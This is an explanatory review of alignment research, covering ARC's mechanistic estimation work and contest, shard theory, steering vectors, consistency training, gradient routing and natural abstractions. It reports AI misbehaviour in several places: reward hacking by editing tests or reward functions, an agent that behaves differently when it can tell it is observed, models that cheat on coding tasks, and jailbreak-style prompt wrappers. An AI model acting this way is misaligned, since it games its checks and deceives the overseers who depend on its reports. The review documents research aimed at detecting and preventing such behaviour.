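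Researchers at the Alignment Research Center found these details only because they were trying to beat sampling, according to the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The basic method had been in print since 2022, but a fault in it went unnoticed until the researchers replaced an informal idea of a good estimate with the requirement to beat sampling.

Another improvement was to store the cumulants more compactly. For 256 neurons, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a factorized form whose size grows with the square of the width n instead of the cube, which makes the algorithm about n times faster.

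They proved how the running times compare. One run of the network takes on the order of n² steps, so sampling takes n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The factorized algorithm reaches the same error in time of order n/ε². The theorem has several conditions:

- the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows
- the nonlinear rule is a polynomial, though the authors expect the result to extend to rules such as ReLU
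- the weights are independent random draws, and the error is an average over such networks
- ε² is at most of order 1/n², and doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n

When ε is larger, the theorem guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling.

Wu and colleagues also ran tests on ReLU networks, because a theorem about very large widths doesn't show what happens at widths people use. They took about 17 billion samples from each network to find the true averages. With 4 hidden layers and width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers the advantage was around 1,000. With 8 hidden layers the advantage disappeared once the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time the algorithms were often slower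 than sampling, since nobody had optimized the code.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's value exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many runs are useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error of under 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every method they compared it with for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer. The new method includes corrections that ARC's method lacked in the 2024 experiment, but it works on random networks, whereas the 2024 experiment used trained language models.

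They also used the estimates for training, which is how ARC hopes to remove failures that nobody has seen. They trained a small network to imitate a larger one with random weights, using gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the loss, without sampling inputs. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

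### A public contest

In late May 2026, ARC opened the problem to everyone through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average activations within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organizers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

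The warm-up round used 8 hidden layers and width 256, and its leading entries seemed to be variants of ARC's third-order algorithm combined with small trained networks. For Phase 1, which had $50,000 in prizes, ARC raised the depth to 32 layers because its own methods do worse on deeper networks. ARC had expected a different outcome, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

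Many of these methods replaced random inputs with carefully chosen ones. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a set of inputs spread very evenly over a sphere and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling baseline. The set is the same for every network, so choosing it requires no knowledge of the weights.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model. One team had built a new mechanistic estimator whose error was 77 percent lower than that of ARC's third-order method. It also beat the fourth-order method by 48 percent at about 1/200 of the cost. Even so, its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

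Another entrant proved that, in an infinitely wide approximation of the 32-layer network, no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs, averaged with nonnegative weights, could improve on the best-known design by more than about 0.02 percent. Further gains would have to come from reducing the computation needed, using negative weights or adapting the method to the particular network. One of the highest-scoring entries with a write-up adapted to the network by using a mechanistic estimate of the first nine layers to correct a sampled result, which reduced the error by about 18 percent.

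ARC's existing algorithms lost on deep networks in Phase 1, but this doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic estimator may exist. ARC's theory also gave reason to expect difficulty with deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. This bound loosens as L/n grows, and L/n was 1/64 (4/256) in their main test but 1/8 (32/256) in Phase 1.

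For Phase 2 the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers and width 1,024, which they said was meant to make cumulant methods more competitive. This returns the depth-to-width ratio to 1/64. If mechanistic methods win under these conditions, that will confirm that they suit wide networks, but it won't show that anyone has solved the problem of depth. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined covariance propagation and sampling, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

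Phase 2 closed to submissions on October 17, 2026. It offered $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. In the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judges say they are most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling or careful tuning. A separate prize for ideas makes sense because an entry can score well without a better understanding of networks. At the end of Phase 1, two entries disappeared from the public leaderboard after achieving scores far better than any published technique could explain. The Phase 2 rules banned all computation that the official operation counter could not count.

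### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied trained networks, though only very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one by one and report the position of the second largest. ARC considers a network explained when it can deduce the network's accuracy from the weights.

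The smallest example reads two numbers, so the second largest is just the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. Call the numbers x₀ and x₁. The network's decision depends on the sign of a quantity of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in different regions of the plane. ARC's researchers found six regions that matter. In four of them, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger to show that the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network makes mistakes only in the thin slivers between its own boundary and the line x₀ = x₁, which gives an error rate of about

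1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured rate and took only a few calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC then applied surprise accounting, its scheme for scoring explanations in bits. Checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four easy regions adds 4 bits, and finding them nearly equal in the other two adds 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits is plausibly about how much selection was needed for training to find it. The analysis also showed how to build a perfect version by hand, in which one neuron holds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀ and the other holds the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁.

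The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every region separately would take too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand this network, but they are less sure than with the first. They also built a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

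The third network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. With 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, it has far too many regions to check, so ARC's researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable function. One approximately stores the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if that number is negative. Others combine to give the largest number outside a particular position. This is useful because leaving out a position changes the maximum only if it held the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second largest. Using this idea, the researchers designed a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 percent of the time.

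But this analysis explains only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons. The other 11 have dense connections, and the approximations accumulate errors that the analysis doesn't track. By ARC's standard, the running maximum isn't yet an explanation, because nobody can use it to calculate that the network's accuracy is 95.3 percent rather than 90. Many researchers would still count it as a real discovery about how the network works.

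ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, they would have to test the method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough. It announced no solution in its later 2026 posts on estimation, and when it launched the contest it still described trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models".

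### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. Christiano and others at ARC argue that trained networks keep all the messiness of random ones and add structure to it, so researchers who can't handle the messiness have little chance of handling the structure. When a study of a trained network leaves many details unexplained, it is hard to tell whether they matter.

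Cumulant propagation fails on trained networks because training can make particular high-order cumulants large. In a wide random network, the corrections get smaller at each order, so the algorithm can safely drop the high-order ones. But if training teaches a neuron to respond only when five features appear together, an algorithm that stops at the third order would miss the resulting large cumulant. No computer could track every cumulant of every order, so the explanation would have to specify which ones to track.

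The results on random networks don't test this part of the theory. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC notes that the explanation can be empty when the parameters are random, because there is no special structure to describe. The theorem is therefore evidence that good estimators exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find explanations for them to use.

The first case with a nonempty explanation that ARC seriously attempted was a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained. The explanation would store polynomial coefficients describing the learned function, and ARC thinks it could collect them during training. Turning the coefficients into an estimate requires adding up a huge number of terms, and by the end of 2025 ARC had only partly worked out how to do this efficiently.

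In the finished method Winer describes, developers would monitor training for new structure, turn that structure into advice for the estimator, and use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. They would then train the model to make that probability small. Waiting until training was over might be too late. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be equally uninformative, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

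Nobody at ARC knows exactly what form the advice should take. One idea is to compress the trained weights by describing them as a random draw from some more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed give a complete and very short description of its network, but recovering the weights from them means repeating the whole training run. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run. ARC's simplest version of the compression idea has a known flaw. A network could begin by scrambling its own weights, and the estimator would then need a short description of the scrambled result instead of the original weights.

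Real inputs are also a problem because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer would allow researchers to sample these inputs, since nothing has shaped the world's data to mislead them, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers. In the simplest case, researchers know that the inputs follow a bell curve but not where its center lies. They would use real examples to locate the center, then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. ARC has spent very little time on this.

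### Why ARC returned to mathematics

Since 2025, ARC has returned to mathematics but kept running experiments for a different purpose. In the 2024 study of language models, Wu and Hilton looked for whatever worked on a realistic problem. Since then, ARC has mostly used experiments to measure how well its methods perform in a setting simple enough for proofs. These measurements helped Wu and colleagues find the faulty terms in cumulant propagation, and the theory predicted how the error would fall with width before they measured it.

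*Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, describes the move from rare outputs of language models to random MLPs. The order of events fits the idea that ARC learned from evidence. In 2024 an estimate based on a single uncorrected presumption of independence did badly, and ARC's later work was about calculating the corrections. But ARC gives a more conceptual reason for the move, the lack of a standard for a good estimate, and doesn't name the 2024 result as the cause.

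AI progress influenced the form of the new work. One reason ARC gives for holding the contest is that a clear numerical target lets language models search for better algorithms. But short timelines alone would not explain a move away from current language models while those were improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded the 2026 paper, though ARC does not mention funders when explaining its change of direction.

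ARC's foundational aim is still to explain trained models of any size. The danger is that it will keep improving its score on random networks, where this is easy, and never reach trained ones. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure. Winer writes that finding good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

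## Shard theory: from an account of values to steering and training methods

ARC looked for explanations that would apply to any trained network. Turner and Pope began by asking a narrower question about how training gives a system its goals, and took the human brain as their main evidence. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) sets out their answer in twelve essays. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes the theory's aim as explaining how an agent's rewards during training relate to the values it ends up with.

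### How reward produces shards

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoc. It illustrates the process with friendship. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward center. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell the joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions in situations like the ones that formed it.

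Reinforcement learning in an artificial network has a similar step. In its simplest form, after the network takes action a in situation s, training changes the parameters by

Δθ = η R ∇log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave the action, R is the reward that followed, and η is again the step size. The gradient points toward parameters that make the action more likely. The reward only scales the step. A large reward strongly reinforces whatever computation led to the action, even if nothing in the network represents the reward.

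Suppose a robot gets a reward for each piece of trash it puts in a bin. The computations active when the reward arrives are probably ones that recognize trash and move the arm, so training strengthens them. If an agent is trained with many kinds of reward in many settings, the theory predicts that it will develop a collection of shards, and that its behavior will depend on which shards are active and how strong they are.

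Shards are simpler than agents. A summary of the theory by Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) describes shards as making bids to a planner. If recalling the taste of juice has often led a baby to choose plans that end with juice, reinforcement will strengthen the habit of recalling it at useful moments. The juice shard does not plan, and it is no more likely to try a new trick than to try any other random action.

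Pope explained the focus on people in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Nobody can list everything that humans value, so any engineer who tries will leave something out. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible colors better than a second painter could, but it misses the brushwork and the smell of the paint. Repeating the process that made the original may also reproduce features that nobody thought to measure. Pope therefore wanted AI systems to form values through a process as close as possible to the human one.

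This strategy requires the two kinds of learning to be alike. Pope argued that brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting their input, and to a lesser extent from reward. The strategy also requires people to learn most of their values instead of inheriting them. Steven Byrnes, whose own model of the brain includes more innate drives, more or less agreed that the genome can specify only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. But he thought simple innate reactions probably play some part in complex tendencies such as forming status hierarchies.

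### "Reward is not the optimization target"

"Reward is not the optimization target", Turner's highest-rated essay in the series, disputed the assumption that a capable agent trained on reward will end up wanting reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The essay claimed that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value the reward signal above everything else, and that a reward function does not describe a goal but only determines how training updates the agent.

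Suppose the trash robot discovers that a person delivers its reward by pressing a button. It could seize the button, but training has strengthened its computations about trash and none about the button, so it doesn't yet want to. If the robot can predict that each press would reinforce button-pressing and eventually make it lose interest in trash, it has a reason to stay away. Byrnes made the same point about cocaine, which a person can avoid ever trying because they know it is addictive.

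Textbook theorems show that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the behavior with the highest reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume the agent explores everything, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Chan objected on more practical grounds that training should favor agents that aim at reward directly, because it selects for agents that get more reward. In a narrow task, many other things correlate with reward, but as the tasks become more varied, fewer correlate with it perfectly. An agent that cares about something imperfectly correlated with reward will sometimes lose reward. Christiano had argued similarly that one should expect an agent to maximize reward at least on training episodes.

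Turner's essay had pointed out that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things. In the discussion with Chan, Turner added that training cannot select for behavior that never occurs. Suppose AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could collect a million points through a glitch that takes 300 exact moves. It would almost certainly never find the sequence, so training would not reinforce it, and the finished program would fall far short of the maximum reward even in training.

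In the same discussion, Turner gave a 2 to 5 percent chance that agents end up making decisions based mainly on something very close to reward, and about a 60 percent chance that they care about it at least somewhat. Chan thought reward hacking was quite likely by default but far from inevitable.

Language models have since weakened one of Turner's arguments. Turner had assumed that an agent would come to care about other things before it knew what reward was. But by the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read about reward and about AIs that seek it, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner withdrew the argument in 2025 and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

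Turner still defends the main claims. Models often cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program, but Turner regards this as an unintended way of doing the task, not as an attempt to raise the reward signal itself. When Anthropic researchers gradually nudged a model toward tampering with its own reward function, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against one kind of reward optimization. A model could also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and an observer could not easily tell those from the same actions done for other reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure this kind of reward-seeking.

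### A restatement, a frame and an open question

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought shard theory mostly restated many machine learning researchers' existing assumption that a neural network is a set of heuristics. He also thought Turner overestimated how many people had made the mistake about reward. A commenter on Chan's summary noted that an older model of the mind already had subagents sending competing bids to a selection mechanism, with reinforcement learning influencing which bids won. Chan agreed that the two had a lot in common.

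Turner answered that "a set of heuristics" suggests many shallow rules side by side, whereas shard theory is about how simple circuits develop during training and interlock until they amount to intelligence. This is a real difference in what to study, but to show that the two views differ in more than that, shard theorists would have to make a prediction that does not follow from the simpler one.

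It is hard to derive such predictions from shard theory, which Turner later wished they had called a "frame". If researchers can explain any behavior by naming a new shard after seeing it, the theory rules nothing out. But it does suggest that researchers can predict behavior in advance by looking at the situations in which the agent was rewarded and expecting each motive to be strongest in similar ones.

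Ngo also objected that supporters of the theory were so eager to reject the idea of a perfectly rational agent that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. This question matters for the hope that an AI with imperfect values would still be safe, because a weak concern for people might influence an agent's decisions while its motives are a loose collection, but nobody knows whether that concern would survive as the agent became more consistent. Turner replied that the question had not been ignored. Turner had once written about it in some detail and had discussed whether shards might converge on a single utility function, but had got stuck before getting past the introductory material.

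### Why Turner moved to experiments

Turner's reasons for switching to empirical work at the end of 2022 included the pace of AI, a wish to make a concrete impact, and fatigue from arguing on the forum LessWrong. Andrew Critch, a fellow researcher, had advised against such arguments. He thought Turner could better win people over by doing something they did not know how to do, then crediting shard theory when they asked how.

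Critch's advice was about persuasion, but Turner also cited a lack of evidence in a separate reply to Ngo's criticism. Some readers had said that everyone already knew the theory, or that they had invented it themselves, and Turner felt that they hadn't understood it. But more theory had also come to seem less important, partly because Turner had not confirmed some basic suspicions by experiment, such as that real systems develop several motives that depend on the situation. These unconfirmed suspicions would have been a good reason to run experiments even if AI had been progressing slowly.

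### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, which Turner supervised. It studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, a type suited to images. It receives a picture of the maze and chooses to move in one of four directions or stay put. In training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 area at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed toward the top-right corner instead.

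To find out whether this choice was predictable, the team studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time, using only the distance between the cheese and the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, both in a straight line and along the path.

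The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for path length. An efficient path-finder would not be affected by how close the cheese is through a wall. The result fits a motive that becomes active when cheese appears nearby.

Next, the team looked for the cheese motive inside the network. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, but also in other ways.

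The researchers then tried to redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that point, in a single channel, to +5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. On 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. At 0.647 per move, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 1 percent, though the network may still arrive after a detour.

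The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese to a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other circuits for finding cheese.

The team also changed the network's behavior by adding or subtracting whole sets of activations. It ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar top-right vector drew the network toward the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not push the network away. If these vectors controlled how strongly the network pursued a goal, both adding and subtracting them should have changed its behavior. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese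 from the network, so the vector may have affected the network's detection of cheese more than its pursuit of it.

The team members had each written down predictions beforehand and invited others to do the same before reading the results. Shard theory suggested that the network would have several goals, each most active in situations like those where it had earned rewards. The results agreed, but the prediction was fairly safe, because the researchers who trained the network had already shown that it sometimes ignored the cheese for the corner. Mini and colleagues chose the network for that reason. People could also predict this kind of behavior without shard theory. One reader, who had talked with the team a little, predicted that the network would generally go to the top right but turn toward the cheese when it was close, because that was the simplest algorithm.

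Another reader suspected that the mixed motives came from imperfect training, and that a slightly better process would produce a network that sought only the cheese. The reader offered even odds that DreamerV3, a stronger learning system, would get the cheese more than 90 percent of the time. Turner expected mixed motives to survive many slight changes to training. The two therefore made different predictions about other networks, so whether the original result counts as a test of shard theory depends partly on how those networks behave. Turner said that the project would not have happened without shard theory, but had not yet worked out how much credit the theory deserved.

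### From the cheese vector to Gemini

The cheese vector was Turner's first idea for interpreting the maze network. In January 2023, after seeing it work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60 percent chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. Turner and several trainees then tried it on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and called the method activation addition. They gave the model two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations that each produced at the same layer. They then added the difference to the activations h for a new prompt:

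h′ = h + c(h_Love − h_Hate),

where c sets the strength. The method requires only one pair of prompts and no training. On models including LLaMA-3 and OPT, it achieved the best results of its time at turning negative text positive and at reducing toxic language, without harming performance on unrelated tasks.

Turner helped popularize steering vectors, and dozens of papers followed, but the idea predates the maze experiment. Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from language models by May 2022, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge. Turner came to the technique by looking for separate motives in a network, but others developed a very similar one without shard theory.

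At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried unsuccessfully to use steering to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's main language model.

Turner's next project at Google DeepMind, which ran from November 2024 to September 2025, changed the model's parameters instead. Language models often give worse answers because of irrelevant details in a prompt. For example, a model may get 2 + 2 wrong if the prompt adds that a math expert usually picks the option "5". If a user wraps a harmful request in special text, the model may carry it out even though it would normally refuse. Developers can train a model on fixed examples of good responses, but these become outdated when guidelines change, and they may come from older, weaker models.

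In consistency training, the model supplies its own examples. Developers record how it responds to the clean prompt, then train it to respond the same way to the altered one. One version, which Chua and colleagues had developed earlier, trains the model to give the same output. Turner's team introduced another, which trains it to have the same activations by penalizing

‖h_altered − h_clean‖².

Both versions outperformed the baselines and made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust. Neither improves the response to the clean prompt, so if that response is bad, the model learns to repeat it. Turner justified the method by citing the problem of outdated examples and did not appeal to shards.

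### Gradient routing

Developers can also control where in a network an ability forms. In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. With gradient routing, developers decide which parts of the network will learn from which data. In the simplest version, the update for parameter θᵢ on example x becomes

θᵢ − η mᵢ(x) ∂L/∂θᵢ,

where the mask mᵢ(x) is 1 if the parameter may learn from the example and 0 if not. To make an ability removable, developers add extra neurons, route the relevant data to them during training, and delete them afterward.

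Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues developed gradient routing with Turner (*Gradient Routing*, 2024). In one test, they trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When they had labeled every such story, leaving them all out of the training data removed the knowledge most durably. When they had labeled only some, gradient routing removed more than leaving out the labeled stories did, but it also made the model worse at stories on other subjects.

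Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labeled stories, they also help predict the unlabeled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

They also tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". At first, deleting the chosen region harmed general text even more than the biology. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on general text, and on two biology documents to see whether the knowledge would come back. Compared with before the deletion, the loss was now 0.182 higher on the biology and 0.032 higher on general text. This means the removal was selective but far from complete, as the typical probability that the model gave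 to the correct next token fell by about 17 percent on the biology and 3 percent on general text.

The experiment closest to shard theory used an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted it to reach the diamond, but in many episodes they could not tell which of the two it had reached. The agent could detect which squares they could check. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could check and to go to it, if it was nearby, when they could not. With gradient routing, one module learned to seek the diamond and another the ghost, and the researchers then used the diamond module alone. When they could check 5 percent of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods did when they could check 30 percent.

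In shard theory's terms, Cloud and colleagues deliberately built two separable motives. Their method also follows the advice in Turner's essay on reward to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximize and work instead on what forms inside the agent. But they base their case for the method on absorption and the dangers of training against an imperfect measure, without appealing to shards.

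### Later work on localizing knowledge and cheating

Several of the researchers went on to develop the method at Anthropic. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied masks directly to the parameters' gradients. The 2024 version had applied them to the gradients of activations, which let more information leak. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For the same general performance, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, but it needed about 6 percent more computation. Restoring the knowledge required retraining the model on 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as after the strictest filtering. After a standard method that makes a finished model forget, it required only 13 million.

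Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own module, so a developer could switch on virology for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With four removable story topics, a single model performed almost as well as five separately trained ones and used a fifth of the training compute. The method also worked on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the study among its own work.

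Turner, now at the research organization FAR AI, returned to gradient routing in 2026 as an adviser alongside Cloud. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the method against reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the program that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitoring program flagged only tests that always passed. When the researchers penalized these tests, the model stopped using them but learned to delete one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26 percent of its attempts. With gradient routing, flagged attempts updated only a spare set of neurons, which the researchers removed after training. Cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the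 model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles without cheating than it had before training. When the researchers added and removed the spare neurons without routing, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating. After training with routing, the model never cheated, even when a prompt told it to. With the same prompt, it cheated on about 30 percent of tasks before this training and 80 percent after training without routing. Without such a prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage. This experiment used only one training run per method. The researchers chose the settings for the reinforcement learning experiments because penalties backfire in them, so the results do not show how common that problem is.

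It is also unclear why the method works. Absorption is one possible reason, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. In small exploratory experiments, the updates separated less clearly between the two sets of neurons than Shilov and colleagues had reported.

All three studies build on gradient routing, but none argues from shard theory. They justify the method as a way to deal with mislabeled data, knowledge that is both useful and dangerous, and unreliable monitors. Turner and Cloud still recruit trainees under the theory's name at MATS, a research training program. *Team Shard*, their MATS page for the winter 2027 group, credits shard theory with helping to produce steering vectors and lists gradient routing among the group's methods. It also invites theory-minded applicants to help formalize shard theory.

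## Natural abstractions: theorems about latent variables and tests on trained networks

Shard theory is about how training gives a system its motives. But a motive to protect people helps only if the system has a concept of a person that roughly matches what humans mean by the word. John Wentworth's program is about where such concepts come from and whether different minds end up with the same ones. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) called the hypothesis an empirical claim and proposed experiments to test it. By the end of 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell had proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, but most of the experiments had failed or gone unpublished.

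### Three claims about concepts

People care about trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of particles, so giving an AI a human goal requires a way to specify which arrangements of particles count as a tree. Wentworth hypothesized that the physical world largely determines this. He split the hypothesis into three claims: for most systems, the information that matters far away fits in a short summary (abstractability); these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language (human compatibility); and many kinds of mind learn them (convergence).

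A gear contains many atoms, but its rotation angle is all that anyone needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason such summaries exist. When balls bounce around in a box, every collision magnifies uncertainty about their positions and speeds. Before long, only quantities that never change, such as the total energy, help an observer predict the distant future. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would lose the same information as a person, so both would have to predict from the same few numbers.

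If all three claims are true, researchers will be able to specify precisely what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. This would solve much of the problem ARC posed in 2021, which was how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. By early 2022, Wentworth thought that he and Christiano had arrived at roughly the same problem.

The hypothesis is mainly about the things people value, and less about human values themselves. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) leaves open whether an AI would naturally have a concept of "human values", or of other possible targets such as corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction).

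An AI could have the right concepts and still be unsafe. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold, but repeats an earlier estimate that ordinary training on human feedback would then have only about a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned AI. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and training would reward an AI for exploiting those mistakes.

### The first experiments

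Wentworth planned to start with simulations. To test the first two claims, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate which information about one part is relevant to distant parts, and check whether that information was compact and matched a human concept. To test convergence, they would train several kinds of network on a simulated world with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. Researchers could then apply it to the real world and check whether it found trees and cars.

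Directly calculating what matters far away means averaging over everything in between, which takes far too much computation. Wentworth gave himself six months to work on the project. His September 2021 follow-up to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* refers readers to a theorem as one of the main results.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so information about the original message can be lost but never regained. If some of that information still gets through a very long line, the later players must be passing it on almost perfectly. Similarly, information that travels far through a physical system must be carried by something approximately conserved, like the energy of a gas.

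*The Plan* (2021) predicted that efficient algorithms for finding abstractions would be ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and that engineers would then apply them to neural networks. A year later, Wentworth reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but had basically failed. The failure was discouraging because the rules are completely known and people easily recognize the patterns that move across the grid.

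In another experiment, Wentworth tried to calculate natural abstractions that were "local", in a certain sense, inside a small network that generated images of handwritten digits. He reported that this one worked quite well. He had not written up either experiment.

Wentworth said he spent most of his research time on theory because an experiment took a few days or weeks, whereas finding the next theoretical idea took much longer. Conferences and training new researchers had also taken more time than he expected. He noted that when theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly, the theory may be diverging from reality, but he did not think the difference was large enough to worry about yet.

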